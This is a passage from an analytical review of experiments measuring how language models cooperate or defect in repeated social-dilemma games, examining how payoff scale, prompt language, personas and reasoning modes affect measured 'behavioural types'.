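| **OpenAI Nano** | Models and scripts | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
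| **Google Flash** | Models and scripts | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| **OpenAI, full size** | Scripts only | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| **Google Pro** | Scripts only | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |

The small models moved sharply in opposite directions. The most quoted figure, OpenAI's fall from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, exaggerates the change because it compares a Mini model with a Nano one. Within the Mini line, the rate fell to 6.3 per cent, still an eightfold drop.

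The larger models do not follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3. Affonso cites Gemini 3 Pro as evidence that Google's increase extends beyond the Flash line, but the next Pro version cooperated much less.

Affonso warns that a company could upgrade its model and unknowingly get an agent that behaves differently. The data support this warning, but Affonso's example gets the size of the change wrong. It claims that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, when the defection rate less than doubles, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. A behavioural type measured in one version is still a poor guide to the next, so researchers should attribute it to a version and not to a developer or product line.

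### Types built from two rates

Affonso sorts the models into types using the two conditional cooperation rates. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates in more than 60 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and in fewer than 10 per cent after its partner defected. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates in more than 60 per cent of rounds after cooperation, but in fewer than 3 per cent after a defection. As descriptions of strategy, these rates have the same limits here as elsewhere.

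Very few choices separate grudge-holders from strict reciprocators. Gemini 3 Pro counts as a grudge-holder because it cooperated after only 2.8 per cent of its partners' defections (5 of 181), while Opus 4.6 counts as a strict reciprocator at 4.5 per cent (8 of 179). GPT-4.1, at 1.5 per cent, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso's table lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence that any of these models differs from GPT-5 Nano is much stronger than the evidence for a difference between the two types.

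Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, cooperated in 14.3 per cent of rounds after its partner cooperated and 22.2 per cent after its partner defected. Affonso describes the model as rewarding partners for defecting. However, the rates combine ten games, so the same pattern could appear without any reaction to the partner if Llama cooperated less in the games where its partners happened to cooperate more. Separate rates for each game would show whether this was the case, but Affonso's paper does not include them.

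### What cooperation in the last round means

Affonso also tracked cooperation round by round and defined three more types by how a model ends the game. "Terminal cooperators" cooperate in more than half of last rounds. The cooperation rate of "strategic exploiters" drops from above 50 per cent in round nine to below 10 per cent in round ten, and that of "unconditional defectors" stays below 20 per cent throughout.

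| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Some models fall between the types. GPT-4.1 has nearly the same curve as Gemini 3 Pro but misses the threshold in round nine by three points, and Sonnet 4.5 fits none of the definitions. The collapse in Gemini 3 Pro is real, though, and it is a clear endgame effect. (Whether the earlier rounds give any warning of it is a separate question.)

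Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 cooperates to the end because cooperation is a "terminal value" for it, something it values for its own sake. But if the model valued cooperation regardless of the partner, it should also cooperate with partners who defect. It did so only 4.5 per cent of the time, so at most it values returning a partner's cooperation.

Plain reciprocity can explain the last-round figure. Suppose Opus 4.6 applied the same two conditional rates in every round, however many rounds remained. It would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds if 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine. Its 55.6 per cent in round nine would require 58 per cent of partners to have cooperated in round eight. Affonso does not report the partners' moves by round, so readers cannot check these shares. But the rates in the two rounds are almost identical, as we would expect from a model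 that reciprocates and has no endgame effect.

This does not show why the model has no endgame effect. It might be disposed to treat a cooperative partner fairly, or it might not adjust for the last round. Fairness appears in the model's written reasoning but may not have caused its choice.

The comparison with people, who cooperate far less in last rounds, is also uneven. Human partners often start defecting before the end, which gives a reciprocator a reason to stop cooperating, whereas a scripted tit-for-tat partner never defects first. A better test would count only last rounds that follow a partner's cooperation, then compare them with the same model's choices in a single-round game. A model that values cooperation for its own sake should cooperate there too.

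### The dispute over reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering cooperate less than those that do not. They ran 15-round public goods games with seven agents each, giving every agent 20 tokens per round and multiplying the pot by 1.6. Each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The prompt described the rules but gave no goal.

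| | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

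The four conventional models all contributed more than any of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. But the two groups also differ in training and, in some cases, developer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by running o3-mini at three levels of reasoning. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. At the highest level, 66 per cent of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30 per cent were 5 or fewer, so more reasoning was associated with more extreme behaviour in both directions. These groups earned about 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

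According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also found that reasoning models are less cooperative. *CoopEval* got a different result in its own experiment, which tested six models or model settings in four single-round social dilemmas. All the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

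The evidence about models without reasoning is more limited than this summary suggests. Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and off, and told it to give only an answer when reasoning was off. But they told the other recent model they count as non-reasoning, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, to think step by step, and did the same with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's cooperation also may not have reflected goodwill, because in some cases it identified one action as better whatever the other player did, and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

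The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning, so there was almost no cooperation for reasoning to reduce. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal and ran 15 rounds, which gave their models more room to differ.

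The models also come from different periods. GPT-4o is the only one in both experiments, and it was fairly cooperative in both. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent models behave like reasoning models even with reasoning turned off, because developers now train all of them on written reasoning. Neither experiment can separate the effect of this training from the effects of the game and the prompt.

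Affonso's data offer a fairer comparison, because three pairs of models differ mainly in reasoning and met the same kinds of partner:

| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| **DeepSeek (V3 and R1)** | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models are small and vary in direction, and a study of 41 models also finds no effect of reasoning variants. Reasoning models do not free-ride as a general rule, though OpenAI's o1 models seem to do so in one public goods game.

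Llama 3.3 70B's results show why none of these tables should be read as a ranking of the models' characters. It was the most generous model in the public goods game, giving 18.7 of its 20 tokens, but in Affonso's ten games it cooperated in 19.9 per cent of rounds, the fifth-lowest rate of 25.

### Models that cooperate when it pays

Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who both defect get 1 point each and two who both cooperate get 2. The models averaged 1.10 points in the single-round version. The average rose to 1.77 when each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, although the instruction to maximise points was the same. Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost always defected in single-round games but averaged 1.81 points when the game repeated, and it opened all of Affonso's repeated games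 by cooperating. This fits self-interested reciprocity much better than cooperation for its own sake.

When the models instead met a new partner every round and could see that partner's record, the average was only about 1.4. Two other arrangements worked better than repetition, each raising the average to more than 1.8. In one, agents could hand their decision to a mediator that cooperated only if everyone used it. In the other, they could sign a contract that fined defectors and paid cooperators. In their written explanations, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by what a rational opponent would do.

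Repetition raised the average score less in a three-player public goods game, from 1.02 to 1.17 on a scale that runs from 1 point if all defect to 1.5 if all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and saw no consistent change. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance is at least one half, so the result does not show that the models ignored the odds.

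### Contributions that help nobody

These results suggest that models respond to incentives, at least when the prompt tells them to maximise points. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with finer changes in the stakes, in a game where contributing is sometimes pointless.

In their collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and everyone then sees what each player paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability $p$.

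An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If everyone pays this share, everyone keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is 36 units at a risk of 10 per cent. The two outcomes are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the group does better by paying nothing when $p$ is lower and by paying exactly the target when $p$ is higher.

At $p = 0$ there is no catastrophe to prevent and the pool is never paid out, so a contribution costs the player money and benefits nobody. Contributing nothing therefore dominates contributing any amount. Concern for the partner might explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and a wish to avoid even a small chance of losing everything might explain contributions in this game at low risk, but neither motive can explain contributions at zero risk.

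Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six copies of five models at 11 levels of risk:

| | Paid at zero risk (out of 40) | Groups that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

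The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, but paid its usual share of about 20 units at every positive risk, whether 10 or 90 per cent. People adjust far more to the level of risk. According to Huynh and colleagues, when people first played this game, half of the games succeeded at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent.

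A high contribution rate can therefore be a default rather than a response to the risk. Almost every copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in every round at every level of risk. At 90 per cent risk, this earns the best possible payoff, and a group that had understood the danger, calculated the odds and shared the contributions fairly would behave the same way. Researchers can distinguish default behaviour from calculation only by changing the stakes, and the most informative change is to a game where cooperation achieves nothing.

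The success rate is misleading as well. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Grok kept only a quarter as much as Gemini because it continued to contribute after the pool was full.

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording explained the contributions. The original prompt called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target, and hinted twice at an equal split. Deleting the hints did not reduce any model's contributions, and the four models still contributed at zero risk when all the wording was neutral. The researchers then added a sentence to the neutral version stating that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. With that sentence, Haiku 4.5 contributed 0.3 units at zero risk and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7.

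This makes it more plausible that the stated goal explains part of the defection in *CoopEval*. It also shows that at least Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can work out that paying is pointless, so an inability to do so doesn't explain their default behaviour. But even with the goal stated, both models paid about 20 units at both 10 and 90 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly paid more at the higher risk, going from 7.7 to 20.1 units. Extreme risk aversion could explain the constant payments at positive risk, but not the payments at zero risk under the other prompts.

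The researchers also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. Testing what these models know about the game would therefore have been a poor way to predict how they play it.

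Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted players who always paid the same amount. Every model except Grok 4.20 adjusted its payments mainly to its partners' behaviour and very little to the risk. The partners' behaviour accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what these models paid, while risk, including its interaction with the partners' behaviour, accounted for at most 5 per cent. For a player who always made the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

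Even so, some of the reactions were wasteful. With five partners who contributed 4 units every round, the group reached the target by round six at the latest. Grok 4.20 contributed another 16.2 units on average after the target was met, and Qwen3-235B contributed another 8.1. The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic errors could explain some of this excess.

Qwen3-235B also tended to withhold its last payment, even when this lowered its own expected payoff. Playing with five scripted players who each paid 2 units per round, it paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, and the group almost always missed the target by that one payment. At 90 per cent risk, saving the 2 units cut its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2. In games among its own copies, it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed the money as when it did not. A model that suddenly pays less in the last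 round may therefore only be reacting to the round number. The drop does not prove that the model has worked out its advantage, which is how Affonso interprets the drop in Gemini 3 Pro.

Paying exactly the fair share made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite look unreliable when one group member was replaced. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but with one Qwen3-235B agent in place of a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because five exact fair shares left no margin for a missing payment. Groups of Haiku 4.5 agents tended to pay slightly too much, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

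These findings come from five models, one game and ten groups per condition, so they do not prove that the high cooperation rates in Affonso's experiment are also defaults. His four prisoner's dilemmas could provide a partial check, because the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 7 points while the reward for mutual cooperation stays at 3. A model that weighs the incentives might cooperate less as the temptation payoff rises, but the published rates combine all four versions, so they do not show whether this happened.

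## Changing the wording, language and stakes of the same game

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes only the units, so an agent with a stable strategy should play the same way. This makes rescaling an unusually clear test of whether an agent's strategy is stable.

Han and colleagues ran this test on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of points. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the partner gets 10. In any one round, defecting lowers a player's penalty by 2 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects. Multiplying all penalties by $\lambda$ changes these reductions to $2\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, so defection still dominates and the ranking of total penalties stays the same.

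The test does not assume that the player is selfish. Scaling all the penalties equally should not affect a player who gives the partner's penalty half the weight of its own, and tit-for-tat does not depend on the penalties at all. Behaviour should change only if the player cares about something that does not scale with the penalties. Suppose that, in a single round, a player dislikes betraying a cooperative partner as much as a penalty of 3. It would cooperate at the original scale, because defecting saves only 2, but it would defect if the penalties doubled, because defecting would then save 4.

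Changing the story around a game is a less controlled test, because the story may suggest what the partner expects. A prompt about friends and one about rival firms can differ in this way even with the same payoff table. In 2023, Lorè and Heydari gave three models four games with different stories, such as diplomacy or friendship. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story and showed little grasp of the payoffs, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both. Newer models can be less sensitive to the story. In the collective-risk game, four of the five models from 2026 still contributed at zero risk after the researchers removed the climate story. Newer models are still sensitive to other details of the prompt, including the size of the numbers.

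### The same game at ten scales

Han and colleagues ran 12,000 games, in which each of six models played a copy of itself 200 times at each of ten scales. The penalty for a lone cooperator ranged from 0.1 at the smallest scale to 10,000 at the largest. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent at eight of the scales, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1000 | Gap (points) |
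|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 41 | 38 | 37 | 43 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 40 | 8 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44 | 54 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 65 | 24 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 79 | 69 | 87 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 68 | 19 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 48 | 49 | 46 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 | 10 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27 | 44 | 82 | 63 | 81 | 88 | 65 | 87 | 64 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 64 | 65 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 7 |

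(Han and colleagues report Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite separately from the other five, because Google marks that version as a preview and later researchers may not be able to test the same one.)

The gap between the highest and lowest values can't be negative, so chance would produce some gap even if scale had no effect. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. About one shuffle in 400 produced a gap as large as the real one for Haiku 4.5, and none did for the other models. The effect of scale therefore seems real in every model, but its size varies greatly. Judging by the margins of error, chance alone would produce roughly half of Haiku's eight-point gap.

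Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more at larger scales, the opposite of what a fixed dislike of betrayal predicts. Qwen cooperated slightly less. These changes partly cancel out, so the averaged curve for the five main models does not describe any of them. It varies by only 15 points, while the individual models vary by 25 points on average.

The effect already appears in the opening move, so the partner's behaviour cannot cause it. Grok's cooperation in round one varied by 76 points across the scales. Number formatting does not seem to explain the effect either, at least in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only model in which the researchers tested this. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about one point, while changing the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten.

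Scale also affected which textbook strategy the agents' play most resembled. Between the smallest and largest scales, the share of Grok agents labelled "always defect" fell from 66.5 to 8.8 per cent, and the share labelled "always cooperate" rose from 18 to 79 per cent. Haiku's cooperation rate was almost the same at both scales, but the share of its agents labelled "always cooperate" fell from 27 to 14 per cent. These labels are least reliable for Haiku and GPT-5.4 Nano, whose moves differed from the nearest strategy in about two rounds out of ten. But the share of Haiku's games that exactly one strategy fitted perfectly, which can be counted without a classifier, also fell, from 20 to 3.5 per cent.

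### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

Each agent's prompt contained either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". This table shows the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | −45.6 | +22.4 |
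| **Qwen3-235B** | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | +57.7 | +68.0 |

At the two smallest scales, five of the six models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen did so at every scale. It cooperated in 7.2 per cent of rounds when called "cooperative" and 79.8 per cent when called "selfish". Its overall rate of 43.5 per cent is the average of these two figures and is far from both. The experiment had no neutral condition, so we don't know how often Qwen would cooperate without either label.

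Han and colleagues suggest that the story in the prompt may have caused the reversal in Qwen and Grok. The story describes a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" could mean helping either the other suspect or the police.

The models may also have mistaken the penalties for points to collect. The game would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options reversed. The option that the researchers count as cooperation would earn a player more points whatever the other player chose, although two players who both chose the other option would get 6 points each instead of 2. A selfish agent that made this mistake would therefore appear to cooperate. Huynh and colleagues suspected the same mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku in their December 2025 experiments with an earlier version of this game, when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size.

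Under either explanation, some of the measured "cooperation" is not cooperation. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded scores matched the payoff table, but this does not show that the models understood the table. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by removing the interrogation story in one version of the game and replacing the penalties with rewards in another.

Consistently misreading the table cannot alone explain the effect of scale, because it would produce the same behaviour at every scale. But the size of the numbers might change how well a model understands the game rather than its tendency to cooperate. Han and colleagues also consider whether fixed parts of the prompt, such as the assigned character, matter more when the penalties are small. This fits Qwen, whose reversed difference shrank from 90 points at the smallest scale to 57 at the largest, but it does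 not explain why the difference changed direction in Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### The same game in another language

At the original scale, cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt (in per cent, with 40 games behind each figure):

| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 44 | 37 | 26 | 69 | 51 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 86 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
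| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 74 | 78 | 81 | 70 | 83 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 42 | 37 | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 88 | 80 | 99 | 54 | 84 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 63 | 65 | 57 | 59 | 74 |

The Chinese and Arabic prompts contain an error. They list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward, so these two columns do not isolate the effect of language. Among the other three languages, cooperation rates still differ by 36 points for GPT-5.4 Nano and about 18 for Haiku 4.5 and Grok. No language made the models more cooperative in general. Vietnamese, for example, produced Haiku's lowest cooperation rate and Grok's highest.

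Language also changed how much a model's cooperation varied with scale. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14 to 100 per cent across the ten scales in English, and from 46 to 100 per cent in French. Testing a model in only one language could therefore give misleading estimates of how cooperative it is and how stable that cooperation is.

Huynh and colleagues had already compared English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They used FAIRGAME, the software framework that Han and colleagues later extended. Models with lower penalties than the others in English often had higher ones in Vietnamese. Huynh and colleagues also found that prompts in Arabic produced the most "always defect" play, and attributed such differences to "linguistic-cultural priming". The error in FAIRGAME's Arabic prompt is a simpler possible explanation of the Arabic result, and the later study does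 not claim a cultural cause.

In their three-player public goods game, each player contributes 10 units or nothing, and the researchers multiply the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing it equally. Each player gets back a third of their own multiplied contribution, so contributing loses them 6.3 units at the lowest multiplier and only 0.3 at the highest. The models contributed more as the multiplier rose, which is a reasonable response to the changed incentives. But cooperation fell faster in Vietnamese than in English, although the payoffs were identical. With only 6 to 10 runs per condition, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

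### Assigned personas

Personas had more predictable effects in that game. When told to be selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 per cent of the time, Mistral Large about 1 per cent and GPT-4o never. Agents chose between contributing money and keeping it, so there were no penalties to misread and cooperating could not be mistaken for cooperating with the police. These were older models, so the contrast with Qwen and Grok is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the interrogation prompt was confusing. Phelps and Russell (2025) also found that GPT models could, to some extent, behave in line with descriptions such as "altruistic" or "competitive".

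Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used short biographies, which are more detailed than one-word personas. Their 20 characters included a trusting psychology student, a car salesman who cares about his own profit and an unemployed man with debts. Four small open models played these characters in Portuguese for 15 rounds. Before each choice, they talked to their partner, GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma.

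Both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Personas that the researchers grouped as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, while self-interested and analytical ones exploited their partner more often. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Phi4 and Ministral cooperated in every round of most sessions, whereas two versions of Google's Gemma played more varied strategies.

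This experiment cannot measure the effect of a persona precisely. It had 160 sessions, one for each combination of character, model and temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output). The analytical group contained only two characters. GPT-4.1 mini had no set policy, so its own tendencies may have contributed to the high level of cooperation, and Ministral often announced its decision before the partner chose.

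Personas may change an agent's preferences without making its choices less consistent. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), four models divided 100 points between two accounts, or between themselves and another agent, in 25 rounds with varying exchange rates. The researchers scored each set of choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the choices fit a single set of preferences. Personas based on characteristics such as age, gender and occupation did not significantly change this score, but they did change the models' preferences in other games. An agent with a prompted persona could therefore still be consistent enough to have a behavioural type.

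Switching the answer format from an open question to a list of answers significantly changed the choices of all four models in about half of the games that Wang and colleagues tested, which included a public goods game.

### Fixed and changing partners

Changing partners every round removes the prospect of reciprocity, so a self-interested player should cooperate less. People cooperate about half as often when researchers shuffle partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tested five small open models, and none showed a comparable drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds under both conditions, and Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners.

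This is weak evidence about language models in general. The researchers ran one 100-round trial for each model and condition, so Gemma's fall could easily be chance. The shuffled condition also removed the record of earlier play with the partner, and the "new" partner was always a copy of the same model without memory, so the experiment changed more than the agent's expectation of meeting the partner again. The recent models in *CoopEval* did respond to the prospect of future rounds.

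### Does the type belong to the model or to the prompt?

Whether cooperation reflects the model or the prompt seems to vary between models. Qwen3-235B's cooperation rate changed by more than 70 points when one word in the prompt changed, so a type based on that rate would describe the prompt as much as the model. Phi4 cooperated under most of the biographies, so its cooperation looks more like a property of the model, though it might be a default that would disappear in another game.

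A sceptic could conclude from these results that models have no behavioural type. Grok's cooperation rate can change from 27 to 91 per cent when only the units change, so its rate at any one scale would reflect that prompt rather than the model. Alternatively, a type could be a stable pattern of responses to different situations. People behave differently at work and at home but still have a character, and Grok could likewise have a lasting tendency to defect when the numbers are small.

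The payoff-scaling experiment gives some support to the second reading. Han and colleagues calculated cooperation rates for 250 combinations of five models, five languages and ten scales. Differences between the models accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in the rates, and each model's own response to scale and language accounted for another 35 per cent. Effects of scale and language that the models shared accounted for only 7 per cent. However, the calculation averages over the two personas, which removes the effect of persona, the largest influence on Qwen's behaviour.

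In a small test of repeatability, the researchers repeated the games with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four scales. Its cooperation rates changed by at most 3.8 points between runs, but differed by up to 18 points between scales. Its pattern of responses was therefore stable, at least over that short period.

The second reading needs a pattern that predicts behaviour in untested situations. Stability alone is not enough, because a fixed network should give about the same average response whenever it receives the same prompt. If a "type" only lists responses to prompts that researchers have already tried, it can never be wrong, but it is also useless for predicting anything new.

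As a rough check, we can use the published rates to predict each model's cooperation at one scale from the average of its rates at the two neighbouring scales. At ×100 the prediction is within about two points for five of the six models, but 22 points too high for Grok. At ×0.25 it is off by 7.5 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 12.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 28 for Grok. Grok's cooperation clearly depends on the scale, but "defects when stakes are small" does not describe the pattern well.

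A stronger experiment would vary the scale, story, language, persona and answer format together, and would include prompts with no persona. Researchers would use part of the results to predict the rest, then repeat the games weeks later. If a model's own pattern predicted its behaviour in new combinations better than both its overall average and the average of all models in the same situation, that would support the second reading. Otherwise, the sceptical reading would be more plausible. Each version should also include questions about which option lowers the player's own penalty, because a misunderstanding could otherwise be mistaken for a change of character.

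Such an experiment would be fairly cheap with small models. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including failed runs.

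## From one game to other games and to real tasks

If a behavioural type is a stable pattern of responses, it should help predict how an agent will play games it has not been tested on. Economists and psychologists have looked for such patterns in people, and their results give some idea of how much consistency to expect.

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had people play several games in which players can pay to benefit others, and several in which they can punish one another. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many measurements. According to McAuliffe et al. (2018), the cooperation games fell under one factor and the punishment games under another. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to pay costs to benefit others, which they called the "cooperative phenotype", though they cautioned that the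 games are not interchangeable. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) also found positive correlations between games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, tested how long such tendencies last. They invited the same people to the laboratory three times, at intervals of two and a half months. Of the 72 people who came to the first two sessions, 68 returned for the last. Each time, the researchers used Fischbacher and colleagues' contribution table to sort participants into conditional cooperators, free riders and others.

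The share of each type hardly changed over the five months, but individuals were less consistent. About two thirds stayed the same type from one session to the next, and half stayed the same type in all three sessions.

In the first session, 58 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators. If everyone had drawn a new category at random each time, with the shares unchanged, 43 to 51 per cent would still have matched across two sessions and 22 to 27 per cent across all three, depending on how the remaining people divide between the other two categories. People's categories are therefore clearly more stable than random assignment would produce, but many people do change category.

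Some of these changes probably come from learning or noise rather than from a change in the person. In one experiment that Volk and colleagues cite, only 37 per cent of 60 people kept the same category through five measurements in a single session. In another, with three sessions a month apart, 43 per cent of people made the same choice every time, and everyone in that group was consistently selfish.

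For a language model, whose network stays fixed, a different game is a more informative test than the same game months later.

### Forty-one models in six games

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, ten players in two groups of five played each game 50 times per model, usually for five rounds each time.

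The table lists the six games. The last column shows what a self-interested player should do in a single play if the other nine do what is best for the group.

| | Each player chooses | Best for the group | Best reply for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest link** | Effort, 0 to 10; everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 10 | 10 |
| **Common pool** | Units to take, 0 to 10; what remains triples and is shared | 0 | 10 |
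| **Common pool with sanctions** | The same, then whether to pay to penalise group members | 0 | Depends on the penalties |
| **Collective risk** | Payment per round, 0 to 10, towards a target of 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **O-Ring** | Units to withdraw for one's own work, 0 to 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Public goods** | How to divide 10 tokens between oneself, the group and everyone | All to the group | Keep all |

(For the collective-risk game, Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25 per round. That would be correct for eight players, but for ten players over ten rounds it is 1.)

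The O-Ring game takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws $w_i$ units from a shared pool of 200, which gives its work a quality of $w_i/10$. A team's output is

$$P = 1000 \times \frac{200-\sum_j w_j}{200} \times \prod_{i \in \text{team}} \frac{w_i}{10},$$

where the sum runs over all ten players and the product over the five members of the team. If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20 units minus what it withdrew. If everyone withdraws 6, each team produces 54.4 and each player earns 14. If one player withdraws only 5, its team produces 45.7 and nobody is rewarded. Withdrawing 10 each also succeeds, but wastes 4 units per player.

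In the weakest-link, collective-risk and O-Ring games, cooperating is therefore in a player's own interest as long as the others cooperate, so these games mainly test coordination. Only the common-pool and public goods games are clearly social dilemmas. The results partly reflect this difference. Play was close to the best group outcome in 64 per cent of cases in the weakest-link game, but in only 2.4 per cent in the public goods game and 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game.

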